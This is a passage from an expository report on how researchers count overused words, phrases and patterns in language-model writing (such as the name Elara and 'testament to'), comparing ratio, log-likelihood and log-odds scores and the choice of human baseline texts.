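# Measuring verbal tics and overused phrasing in language model outputs

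## What counts as a verbal tic

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use some words, phrases, sentence structures and punctuation marks far more often than people do in comparable writing. Users and researchers call these habits verbal tics. Researchers now count them and look for ways to get rid of them, though the literature is small.

Character names are the clearest example. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". The name Elara appeared in 13.1% of the stories and Elias in 26.5%. In a corpus of 2,700 contemporary English novels, the rate of "Elara" rounds to zero. The journalist Max Read relays reports that GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, all made by different companies, produce the same few names.

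A similar tic in essays and advice is the formula "it's not X, it's Y", which denies one description and replaces it with another. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the patterns that models use far more than people do.

Neither habit is an error in any one text. An editor who saw only one story about a woman named Elara would have no reason to change the name. The contrast formula can also be harmless. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studies the formula's Mandarin equivalent, gives the example of a computer whose bottleneck "is not the CPU, but disk I/O". That contrast is useful to someone who has just upgraded the processor and seen no gain. The habits become a problem when the name recurs in story after story, or when the formula repeatedly corrects views that nobody held.

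### Frequency and need

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and public complaints, defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". Recurrence can be observed across comparable tasks or over a long conversation. Counting can't show that an expression is only weakly tied to need, because useful expressions also recur. A database manual repeats "transaction" on every page because it has to describe transactions. "However" and "in the next step" recur in good explanations and help the reader follow them. Reassurance may be the right response every time someone makes a painful disclosure.

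For this reason Wu and colleagues propose two measures for a pattern *p* over *N* responses:

$$I_p=\frac{\text{responses containing } p}{N},\qquad U_p=\frac{\text{responses with at least one unneeded use of } p}{N}$$

If a model writes "however" in 80 of 100 answers and annotators object to it in two of them, *I* is 0.80 and *U* is 0.02, and the word is merely common. *I* can be computed by string matching, but *U* requires a person to judge every passage, which probably explains why most of the literature reports something closer to *I*.

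Peng and colleagues make this judgement with a decision tree for "not X, but Y". They first check for outright defects, such as rejecting something true or attributing a view to someone who does not hold it. They then check whether the context gave any reason to consider X, and whether rejecting X adds anything new. The CPU sentence passes if the user has mentioned the processor, but fails if nothing has brought it up or if the answer already ruled it out two paragraphs earlier.

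They applied the tree to 307 uses from five commercial models. Only 1.3% were defective, while 52.8% were correct but unneeded and 45.9% served a purpose. Among 33 human uses, 63.6% served a purpose and a third were unneeded. These percentages are rough because the human sample is tiny and a language model assigned the labels before an audit. But they suggest that people also write unneeded uses, though less often, and that a filter deleting every instance would remove many sentences that served a purpose.

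The cost of an unneeded phrase also adds up in a way that is easy to underestimate. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP). Two of the authors read sampled uses without knowing their source and marked the ones that annoyed them. For papers from 2026 the rates were 11.5% and 8.3%, so roughly nine uses in ten passed without complaint. If each use annoys a reader with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a paper with *k* uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

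$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The median 2026 paper uses the phrase six times. If each use has a probability of *p* = 0.115 of being annoying, such a paper has a 52% chance of containing at least one annoying use. Averaged over all the 2026 papers, the estimate was 51% for one annotator and 42% for the other, compared with about 1% or less for papers from 2019. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the annotators expected to find the newer uses more annoying and seldom agreed on which ones were. Even so, a phrase that is fine in nine uses out of ten can still be annoying at least once in half of the papers if each paper uses it several times.

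### Words, phrases, patterns, punctuation, frames

The smallest tics are single words. "Delve" and "intricate" are the usual examples from expository prose, and character names in fiction also count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) chose names as their test case in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* because a name is a single choice that persists through the whole story, which makes it unusually easy to isolate and count.

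Stock phrases are often more telling than single words, because each word in them may be ordinary on its own. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of generated texts built to match existing corpora of English and Czech. In the English part, "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words, compared with 7 in the human reference corpus. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the generated text and never in the human corpus.

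A verbal tic can be a sentence pattern, such as "It's not X, it's Y." The words change with each use, so a list of banned phrases will miss most instances. Another such pattern is grouping things in threes, which Dead Language Society's *Why ChatGPT writes like that* traces to the classical tricolon, such as Caesar's *veni, vidi, vici*.

The em dash is the best-known punctuation habit, but other marks also shift in frequency. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with versions reworked by a model, and found that the reworked versions had more commas, possibly more dashes, and fewer brackets.

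The last group consists of stock openings and closings, such as praise for the question or an offer of further help. Repeated titles are an equivalent in fiction. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection, 56% of the stories from Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Routine praise is close to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts do not warrant it, but Wu and colleagues distinguish the two. An assistant can open every answer with a compliment and still correct the user's mistake, or it can endorse a false belief without using any stock phrases.

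### Tokens, probabilities and loops

Why a model should return to the same name so often is easier to see with some of the machinery in view. A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Catatonic", in an example from Paech and colleagues, may split into "cat" and "atonic". At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

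$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the whole procedure for the next position.

Because the formula is exponential, modest differences between logits become large differences in probability. If a story has reached the word "Princess" and the only candidates for the next token are "Elara" with a logit of 5, "Nadia" with 3 and "Freya" with 2, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. A setting called temperature divides all the logits before this step, so lowering it makes the top candidate even more likely and raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

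In *AI Names*, Voss had noticed that Claude kept proposing Voss's own surname for fictional characters, and so sent it the same request 100 times, for the name of a spaceship pilot in a novel. Claude answered "Kira Voss" 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. Any one of those answers looks reasonable on its own. Each request was made with no record of the earlier answers, so the model had no information about the repetition. Half of the answers were one of these two names because the model gave them that much probability.

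Looping is a different fault from a verbal tic, although both are called repetition. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B received the first paragraph of the novel *Sandman Slim* and had to continue it for 2,000 tokens. The continuation fell into a loop and later repeated the opening paragraph. Loops develop because a passage becomes more likely to recur after it has appeared once or twice in the text the model is continuing. A reader can identify a loop from a single output, without comparing it with human writing.

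Repetition within one text and repetition across texts need different remedies. Paech and colleagues discuss DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a sampling method that penalises sequences that have already occurred in the current text. It reliably stops loops but does not address the overuse of the name Elara, which may appear in ten thousand separate stories without any one of them repeating a sequence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues make the same criticism of prompting for more variety, because each prompt affects only one request and the names repeat across requests.

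Repetition loops can also inflate a count of tics. In the Czech half of *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, several models, especially Gemini variants, sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, which accounts for part of the extra formulaic language there. A single looping output can contain a phrase hundreds of times, and a count of total occurrences includes every repetition. Wu and colleagues count the responses that contain a phrase, which guards against this because each response counts only once.

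Most phrase counts use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Testament to" is a bigram, and "a testament to" is a trigram. The share of n-grams that are distinct also gives a rough measure of how formulaic a body of text is. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared this share in about eight million words each of generated and human prose. Distinct trigrams made up 47% of all trigrams in the generated text and 66% in the human text.

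### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Turning it into an assistant takes further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, a human rater or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs.

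Several tics seem to enter during this later training. "Testament to" is rare or absent in the base models in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* but common in tuned models from different companies, perhaps because developers train on text that other models wrote. Peng and colleagues measured the Mandarin "not X, but Y" in five families of open models. It became more frequent after SFT in all five, and more frequent again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version to test. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such increase in "rather than" across the training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. When a tic appears may well depend on the tic and on the data.

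Frequency in the training data is a poor explanation for verbal tics in at least one case. Hamilton and Mimno searched the later training data of OLMo 3, whose developers publish it, for 11 words that dominate generated stories, including Elara, Elias and "lighthouse". Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data (3.9%) contained any of these words, compared with 88.3% of the stories that the four models generated.

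Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that some of this comes from how raters compare answers. A rater who compares two answers sees each phrase once. If the phrase makes an answer look a little more careful or vivid, the rater gives that answer credit, and the comparison doesn't capture how annoying the phrase becomes with repetition. Nobody has yet tested this by retraining a model with and without the suspect pairs, but it is consistent with the fact that both Elara and the contrast formula are unobjectionable in a single text.

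### Slop, authorship and quality

Much of the literature calls tics "slop", but this report uses "tic" because "slop" has at least two meanings. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) adopts the Oxford definition, which covers material made with a language model that people often regard as low-quality or inaccurate. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and the answers included repetition, irrelevance, factual error, bias and wordiness. Paech and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for phrasing that a model overuses relative to human text. By their usage, "Elara" is slop even in an excellent story. An invented statistic in an original sentence is slop by the Oxford definition, but no phrase count would detect it.

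People also often confuse three claims in public argument: that a pattern is overused, that a model wrote the text, and that the text is bad. Counting how often a pattern appears in two bodies of writing can settle whether it is overused, given a fair human baseline. Authorship is a claim about one document. Researchers attribute the rise of certain words in published text, called marker words, to language models. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers can use these words to track change across thousands of papers, but not to show who wrote any one of them. Peng and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measurements.

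There are good reasons not to treat overused phrasing as proof that a model wrote a text. One is that people's usage changes. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research finding that "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT overuses became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Models also learned their punctuation from people, as 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* points out. Treating overuse as proof can also harm human writers. A writer on McGill University's website describes giving up dashes, semicolons and groups of three for fear that somebody would flag the work as machine-made. Perhaps the strongest single marker is the full name "Elara Voss". According to *The Ghost Couple* (2026), the name had no presence before language models and now appears in at least 62 books on Amazon. Even so, a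 person who used it could have picked it up from another of those books.

A text's quality is also separate from whether it contains verbal tics. Shaib and colleagues note that human writing can read as slop and that not all generated text does. An answer can be accurate and useful despite being full of stock phrases, or entirely wrong without containing any tics.

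## Scoring words and phrases against human text

Finding the words and phrases a model overuses takes several steps. The choices made in those steps determine whether the list consists of invented names, ordinary verbs or terms that are frequent in the sample only by chance.

### From outputs to a ranked list

Paech and colleagues published their settings along with their method, which makes it a good one to follow. They had each model write a story for each of 2,000 prompts from a collection of Reddit writing prompts. They needed many prompts because a story's vocabulary depends partly on its prompt. Stories about a shipwreck, for example, will mention a mast whoever writes them.

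A program then splits the stories into words, bigrams and trigrams. For the bigrams and trigrams, it first removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "her" and "against". "Heart hammered against her ribs" becomes "heart hammered ribs", as do the versions with "his" and "my", so the program counts them all as the same cliché. But a phrase made up of stop words, such as "it's not just", disappears, and "testament to" survives only as "testament" joined to the next content word. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) object to stop lists for a similar reason in *Fightin’ Words*, a study of how the parties in the US Senate differ in vocabulary. In speeches about abortion, a stop list would delete "her", which Democrats can hardly avoid when they state their position.

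Next, the program divides each count by the length of the text. Monroe and colleagues show that raw counts favour whichever party talks more. In the abortion speeches, they made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words. Similarly, without this step, a model whose stories run longer than the human ones would appear to overuse nearly every word.

Finally, the program divides the model's frequency for each pattern *p* by the human frequency and sorts the results. The quotient is the over-representation ratio:

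$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Paech and colleagues keep the top 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams from the sorted lists. They call these 200 items the model's "slop fingerprint" and use it to compare models.

The human frequencies for single words come from wordfreq, a software library of general word frequencies. Those for bigrams and trigrams come from a mix of Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. A word's ratio and a trigram's ratio therefore have different denominators and should not be compared. Whether these are the right human texts is a large question in itself.

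### What a ratio of 85,513 means

In the results Paech and colleagues report for gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, "elara" has the highest ratio, at 85,513, followed by "unsettlingly" at 3,833, "shimmered" at 2,882 and "stammered" at 2,043. Among trigrams, "heart hammered ribs" has a ratio of 1,192 and "voice trembling slightly" has one of 731.

These figures show that gemma's fiction differs from the human texts, but not how often the model uses the name. If Elara made up one word in a thousand in gemma's stories, a ratio of 85,513 would put the human rate at about one word in 85 million. The ratio would be the same if the rates were one in ten thousand and about one in 855 million, but a reader would meet the name in gemma's stories about a tenth as often.

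Much of a ratio's size comes from its denominator, the word's frequency in human text. A word that people use once in every thousand words can't have a ratio above 1,000, even if the model wrote nothing else, so no common word could approach Elara's score. A name that almost nobody used before will have an enormous ratio as soon as a model adopts it. Elara's score of 85,513, compared with 2,882 for "shimmered", therefore doesn't mean that Elara is thirty times as annoying.

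The denominator is also least reliable where it is smallest. If a human corpus contains a name once, finding a second use would halve the ratio. If the corpus doesn't contain the name at all, the ratio is undefined. Monroe and colleagues found the same problem with odds ratios, which for rare words are almost identical to ratios of frequencies. When discussing abortion, Republicans had 5.4 times the odds Democrats had of using some form of "baby", which is informative, but the ratio for the less informative word "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

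### Patterns that the human corpus lacks

One way to deal with zero counts is to separately select patterns that never occur in the human corpus. When Paech and colleagues compile 2,000 items for gemma-3-12b to avoid, they reserve 920 places for over-represented words that occur in the human corpus and 80 for words that don't. Bigrams and trigrams each get 300 places for phrases that occur in the corpus and 200 for phrases that don't. This avoids dividing by zero, but the number of unattested words and phrases on the list depends on the chosen quotas.

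The more common remedy is additive smoothing, which adds a small constant *a* to every count before dividing. With counts *c* in corpora of *N* words and a vocabulary of *V* distinct words, the smoothed ratio is

$$\rho_a=\frac{(c_{\text{model}}+a)/(N_{\text{model}}+aV)}{(c_{\text{human}}+a)/(N_{\text{human}}+aV)}$$

and when the two corpora are the same size it reduces to $(c_{\text{model}}+a)/(c_{\text{human}}+a)$.

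Suppose a model corpus and a human corpus each contain a million words. Word A occurs 30 times in the model corpus and never in the human one. Word B occurs 600 times in the model corpus and 100 times in the human one. With *a* = 1, A scores 31/1 = 31 and B scores 601/101, or about 6, so A ranks first.

But A's score depends mostly on the constant. With *a* = 0.5 it is 61, and with *a* = 0.01 it is 3,001, while B's score stays at about 6. Smoothing allows the division but adds no information about how rare A is in human writing. When Monroe and colleagues smoothed the Senate counts, obscure words still dominated both ends of the list. "Bankruptcy" scored as strongly Democratic because one senator had proposed an amendment to stop abortion clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy.

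Excluding rare words doesn't help much either. A cut-off removes the worst cases, but the rarest remaining words then get the highest ratios. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a list in Levitt and Dubner's *Freakonomics* of baby names that supposedly signal highly educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and the list included Lucienne, Glynnis, Dov and Akiva. Monroe and colleagues suspect that most of the listed names barely met that minimum.

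### Log-likelihood

The ratio takes no account of how much evidence lies behind it. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed a score that does. It compares two explanations of the counts. On one, both corpora have the same underlying rate *p* for the word, and the observed difference is luck. On the other, each corpus has its own rate. If the word occurs $k_1$ times in $n_1$ words and $k_2$ times in $n_2$ words, the likelihood of a count under a given rate is, up to a factor that cancels,

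$$L(p,k,n)=p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the score is

$$-2\log\lambda=2\left[\log L(p_1,k_1,n_1)+\log L(p_2,k_2,n_2)-\log L(p,k_1,n_1)-\log L(p,k_2,n_2)\right]$$

where $p_1=k_1/n_1$, $p_2=k_2/n_2$ and $p=(k_1+k_2)/(n_1+n_2)$.

For words that make up a tiny part of the text, this is very nearly

$$2\left[k_1\ln\frac{k_1}{E_1}+k_2\ln\frac{k_2}{E_2}\right]$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the counts that a shared rate would predict. A count of zero contributes nothing to the sum, so the formula needs no smoothing.

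Word A has 30 occurrences in all, so a shared rate predicts 15 in each corpus, and the score is 2 × 30 × ln 2, or about 42. Word B has 700, so a shared rate predicts 350 in each. Its score is

$$2\left[600\ln\frac{600}{350}+100\ln\frac{100}{350}\right]=2\,[323.4-125.3]\approx 396.$$

B now ranks first because chance is much less likely to produce a gap of 500 occurrences than a gap of 30. If there were no real difference, a score would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. Both words score well above 3.84.

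Older tests, such as Pearson's chi-squared, assume that counts follow a bell curve, and Dunning showed that this assumption fails badly for rare words. Rare words include ordinary ones such as "headache", "winter" and "meat", which each occurred fewer than five times in half a million words of Reuters reports. If a word has an expected count of 0.01 in a passage of 100 words, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%, but the bell curve gives a chance of less than one in 10²².

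The weakness of log-likelihood is that it measures confidence that a difference exists, not how large the difference is. Suppose a common function word occurs 51,000 times per million words in the model corpus and 50,000 times in the human one. No reader would notice that 2% difference, but it scores about 10, while a word that occurs five times against none scores about 7. The score is also positive whether the model overuses a word or avoids it, so somebody has to check the direction. It makes sense to report log-likelihood next to a ratio, and UCREL, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, has a standard tool for this, the *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*.

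### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues combine size and confidence in one score. They start from the odds of a word, its frequency divided by the frequency of everything else, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two corpora's odds. Before doing so they add imaginary text to each corpus, in which every word occurs at the rate one would expect in advance. In statistical terms this is a Dirichlet prior. If the imaginary text has $\alpha_0$ words, of which $\alpha_w$ are the word *w*, then

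$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{k_1+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-k_1-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{k_2+\alpha_w}{n_2+\alpha_0-k_2-\alpha_w}$$

The formula looks like smoothing, and if $\alpha_w$ is the same for every word it amounts to the same thing. There are two changes. The added amount is now proportional to how common the word is, so "the" receives far more imaginary occurrences than "nuclear". And the score divides the result by its estimated standard error, which gives a z-score:

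$$z_w=\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{k_1+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{k_2+\alpha_w}}}$$

An imaginary text of 100,000 words, in which A and B occur at their average rates across the two corpora, adds 1.5 occurrences of A and 35 of B to each corpus. For A, the log-odds ratio is ln(31.5/1.5), or 3.04, with a standard error of 0.84, so *z* is about 3.6. For B, it is ln(635/135), or 1.55, with a standard error of 0.095, so *z* is about 16.3.

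| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and human counts per million words | 30 and 0 | 600 and 100 |
| Extra occurrences per million words | 30 | 500 |
| Ratio without smoothing | undefined | 6 |
| Ratio after adding 1 | 31 | 6 |
| Log-likelihood | 42 | 396 |
| Log-odds z-score | 3.6 | 16.3 |

In the Senate speeches, the z-score gave high ranks to familiar words from the abortion debate, such as "woman" and "right" for Democrats. But "the", "of" and "be" still ranked too high among Republican words. When Monroe and colleagues based the prior on Senate speech across many topics, forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal" and "brain" replaced them.

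Zero counts still cause some problems with this method. The formula for the standard error assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, which can't be true of a word missing from the human corpus. A's z-score falls to 0.8 if the prior adds only 0.01 occurrences, while B's stays between 13 and 17 for any imaginary text of up to a million words. The error is at least a cautious one, because a weak prior moves A down the list, whereas a small smoothing constant moves it to the top.

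Sorting by ratio is probably still the better way to find the invented names a model favours, because a ranking by log-likelihood would fill the first 120 places with common words. Words like B are more likely to be what makes a model's prose tiresome.

### Thirty uses in one story

All of these scores count A's 30 occurrences as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If they all come from one story, A may just be the main character's name, in which case the other 29 uses add no evidence about the model's habits.

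Dunning acknowledges that successive words in a text are not independent, but considers the assumption of independence workable because the dependence fades quickly with distance. For a character's name, though, the dependence lasts until the story ends. The simplest fix is to count stories instead of words. If each corpus has 1,000 stories, and A occurs in 30 of the model's stories and none of the human ones, the log-likelihood score is still about 42. If A occurs in only one of the model's stories, the score is 1.4, which is not evidence that the model overuses it.

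A word's dispersion is how evenly it is distributed across the texts in a corpus. Paech and colleagues account for dispersion by including a pattern in a model's fingerprint only if it occurs under at least three different prompts. This excludes a name that appears in only one story, however often it is repeated there, but keeps "Elara", which appears in otherwise unrelated stories.

Three prompts out of 2,000 is a low threshold, and the rule can't separate a model's habits from vocabulary that several prompts call for. "Containment" and "addendum" are on the fingerprints of about three quarters of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. This is probably because some of the prompts invite stories written as official reports, which are rarer in the human corpus, rather than because so many models share a stylistic preference for these words.

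### Rate and incidence

Counting stories instead of words also changes what the result means. The number of occurrences per thousand words is a rate, while the share of responses that contain a pattern at least once is its incidence, which Wu and colleagues define as *I*. One can't replace the other, because the same number of occurrences can be spread across many stories or concentrated in a few. In one of Paech and colleagues' tests, the model mistral-small-3.1 produced the trigram "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts. It could have used the phrase once in almost every story, or three or four times in each of thirty stories.

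The length of the outputs affects the two measures differently. If a pattern occurs at random at a rate of *r* per thousand words, the share of responses of *L* words that contain it is

$$I=1-e^{-rL/1000}$$

so incidence rises with length even though the habit hasn't changed. A closing offer of help behaves in the opposite way. It occurs once per response however long the response is, so its incidence stays put and its rate falls.

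| Length of response | Phrase scattered at 1 per 1,000 words: incidence | Closing offer in every response: rate per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 18% | 5 |
| 1,000 words | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 words | 95% | 0.33 |

Simply making a model's answers longer would therefore seem to make its stock phrases worse by one measure and its stock endings better by the other. The same distortion affects any comparison between short model stories and human novels, because almost any phrase occurs at least once in a novel.

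Cutting all texts to the same length removes most of the difference, but it also removes the endings. In the settings that Paech and colleagues published for gemma-3-12b, the prompt specifies 1,000 words, but the program stops the model after 1,000 tokens. Punctuation and fragments of words use up tokens too, so a story of the requested length would break off before its last lines. Fingerprints made this way probably miss some of the tics that appear mainly at the end.

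### Testing on fresh text

A search for tics makes many comparisons. Paech and colleagues' settings allow for up to 200,000 different words, not counting phrases. If each word has a one-in-twenty chance of crossing the threshold by luck, as many as 10,000 words could look over-represented even if the model wrote exactly like the people in the baseline.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard protection, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. For 200,000 words, it raises the log-likelihood threshold from 3.84 to about 27. A and B both exceed this threshold, but so would a character's name from a single story, because the correction does not account for dispersion.

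Even with a strict threshold, the highest scores in a sample are partly due to chance. For example, if the model and the human writers both use each of 10,000 words once per million words on average, about 37 of those words will occur five or more times in a million words of the model's text. About 13 of those 37 will be missing from a million words of human text. Adding 1 to each count gives those 13 words ratios of 6 or more, as high as B's. In another million words from each side, the same 13 words would average one occurrence each in both texts.

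Researchers can check whether a pattern is overused or only scored high by chance by finding patterns in one set of model outputs and human texts and measuring them in a separate set. The human texts need to be split too, because a word can also reach the top of the list by happening to be absent from the human texts used to find it. The split should be by prompt. Otherwise, two stories about the same shipwreck could fall in different sets, and words specific to that topic could appear overused in both.

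Paech and colleagues follow this practice when they measure how well they can suppress a model's tics, testing on 1,000 prompts held out of training and 96 from a different collection. But they calculated their published ratios from the same 2,000 outputs they used to select the patterns. Chance could account for the whole effect when a phrase has a handful of occurrences and a ratio of 6, but it can hardly matter for "elara", which recurs across unrelated prompts and has a ratio in the tens of thousands.

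Another useful check is to run the method on texts that should not differ. Monroe and colleagues applied a stricter version of their model, which sets weak differences to exactly zero, to Senate speeches congratulating home-state sports teams. It found almost no partisan vocabulary, only very slight preferences for "football" among Republicans and for "great" and "women" among Democrats. The equivalent for verbal tics would be to compare two halves of the human corpus, where any phrase the method flags as overused is a false alarm.

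## Choosing the human baseline

Comparing two halves of a human corpus can reveal a faulty method, but not whether the corpus contains the right texts. If the baseline texts come from a different genre, decade or country than the one the model was writing for, the score mixes that difference with the model's own habits, and no formula can separate the two afterwards.

### Genre

Genre probably inflates some of the word ratios that Paech and colleagues report, such as the 2,043 for "stammered". Their baseline for single words is wordfreq, whose sources include Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit, according to 404 Media. Novelists use "stammered" to describe how characters speak, which encyclopaedia editors rarely need to do, so human fiction would also score well above 1 on this word. If human fiction used "stammered" 50 times as often as wordfreq's mixture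 does (an invented figure), the ratio against fiction would be about 41, which is still heavy overuse. Genre can't explain the ratio for "elara", because the name is almost absent from human novels too.

The obvious remedy is to use the same mixture of genres for the human and model texts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* does this with BE21, a corpus of 500 excerpts of recent British English from many kinds of writing. It gives each model the first 500 words of an excerpt, asks for a continuation in the same manner and style, and uses the rest of the excerpt, about 1,500 words, as the human text for comparison.

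The models used "testament to" 222 times per million words, against 7 for people. Matching makes this gap easier to believe, because it can't be the result of the models writing more obituaries than people did. But BE21 has only about a million words, so 7 per million means about seven occurrences. With so few, the true human rate could plausibly be from 3 to 14 per million, which puts the ratio between about 15 and 80.

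The Czech half repeats the procedure with 676 texts from Koditex, a Czech corpus of similar design. The researchers used only written texts, took one sample from each source and left out translations, which might have been partly produced by machine. The most common four-word sequence in the human corpus, the Czech for "regardless", occurs 15 times per million words. The most common one in the generated corpus occurs 346 times per million, largely because of looping Gemini outputs. "It is important to realize", a more ordinary tic, occurs 71 times per million, nearly five times as often as the most common human sequence.

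However, this Czech comparison is less well matched than it looks. The human counts imply a corpus of nearly 11 million words, which would require 676 excerpts to average 16,000 words each. The human list also includes a colloquial spelling of "I think that", which looks like transcribed speech. The human figures therefore probably cover all of Koditex, while the models continued only written texts.

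In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues applied a similar design to 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, had each write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second human passage. They counted individual words, as well as 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe how kinds of writing differ.

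GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. For example, it wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows," which has two. It used nominalisations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. It used passives that name no agent about half as often as people did. The ratios for some words were much larger, at 162 for "camaraderie" and 155 for "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs. Base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates than the tuned versions were. All six models date from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models.

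Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of these words would pass unnoticed in a novel, but stand out because the models also use them in news reports and academic prose. A ratio averaged over six genres can't show this. A model that wrote "tapestry" only in stories and a model that wrote it only in news reports could have the same ratio of 155, but only the second would sound odd to most readers. The ratios therefore need to be broken down by genre, even when the human baseline matches the overall mixture of genres.

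Findings from one genre may also not hold in another. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human passages from generated ones, then tested them on abstracts of scientific preprints. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifiers trained on base Llama models did no better than guessing. The generated abstracts came from an older model, GPT-3.5, so the change of genre may only partly explain the drop.

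### Topic and prompt

A continuation design also controls for topic. If the first 500 words describe a wrestling match, the model and the human writer will both continue writing about wrestling. With a baseline of unrelated texts, differences in phrasing may come from differences in topic.

But the instruction to continue a text can itself affect a model's wording. Llama 3 8B Instruct used the word "continuation" at 52 times the human rate, partly because it sometimes opened with "Here is the continuation of the text". *AI Brown and AI Koditex* provides both a raw version of its texts and a cleaned version with such announcements removed. The cleaned version is better for studying prose style, where the announcements are noise, but a study of how assistants begin their answers needs the raw version because it would count the announcements as tics.

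Model refusals can also change the human baseline. Reinhart and colleagues began with 12,000 texts and kept 8,290 after dropping any text for which at least one model refused or gave an unusable answer. If models refuse mostly violent or sexual passages, the remaining human texts are milder than ordinary English. The comparison would then understate how much less the models swear than people do. Even with the remaining texts, the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

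Matched continuations also measure something slightly different from what most users see. A model given 500 words of a thriller and told to imitate it has more help in sounding human than a model answering a bare question, which may well show stronger default habits. Prompts therefore deserve as much attention as baselines, but they seldom get it. Toney and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 comparisons of human and generated text and, according to *llm style*, a set of annotated research notes, found that most had not explored the effect of varying the prompt.

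### Period

Paech and colleagues include old books from Project Gutenberg in their baseline for bigrams and trigrams. Victorian novels have no mobile phones, so a phrase like "phone buzzed" could look overused in any story set in the present, even one written by a person. Old books can also hide a tic, such as overuse of "countenance", which is common in Dickens but rare in writing today. The baseline also includes Reddit stories, which reduce both errors by an amount that depends on their share of the mixture.

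The ratios for single words avoid this problem, but wordfreq's data ends in 2021. Human vocabulary keeps changing, and any later change that a model picks up will look like the model's own habit when compared with a fixed baseline. Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* shows that "explore" had been gaining on "investigate" for about 25 years in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and that the shift began long before ChatGPT. A model that matched current usage would appear to overuse "explore" when measured against papers from the 1990s.

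Newer text also has problems as a human baseline. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Robyn Speer gives generated text on the web as the first reason for ending updates: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Speer's example is "delve", whose overall frequency rose by an order of magnitude because of ChatGPT. Another reason was access to data, since Reddit no longer offers free public archives and X does not release its raw feed. Speer also no longer wanted to build anything that might benefit generative AI.

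Even a little machine text in the baseline does a lot of damage to a large ratio. Suppose people use a phrase at rate *h*, a model uses it *R* times as often, and a share *c* of the supposedly human baseline comes from that model. The measured ratio is then

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{Rh}{(1-c)h+cRh}=\frac{R}{1-c+cR}$$

which can never exceed 1/*c*. With 10% contamination, a true ratio of 32, roughly that of "testament to", would come out at about 8. With only 1% contamination, the ratio of 85,513 for "elara" would come out at about 100. Real contamination comes from many models with different habits, so the loss would usually be smaller, but it would fall hardest on the worst tics.

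The safest compromise is probably text from the last few years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. BE21 was chosen partly for this reason. Such a baseline will slowly become outdated, and it can't show whether people have since adopted a word themselves.

### Writers' proficiency

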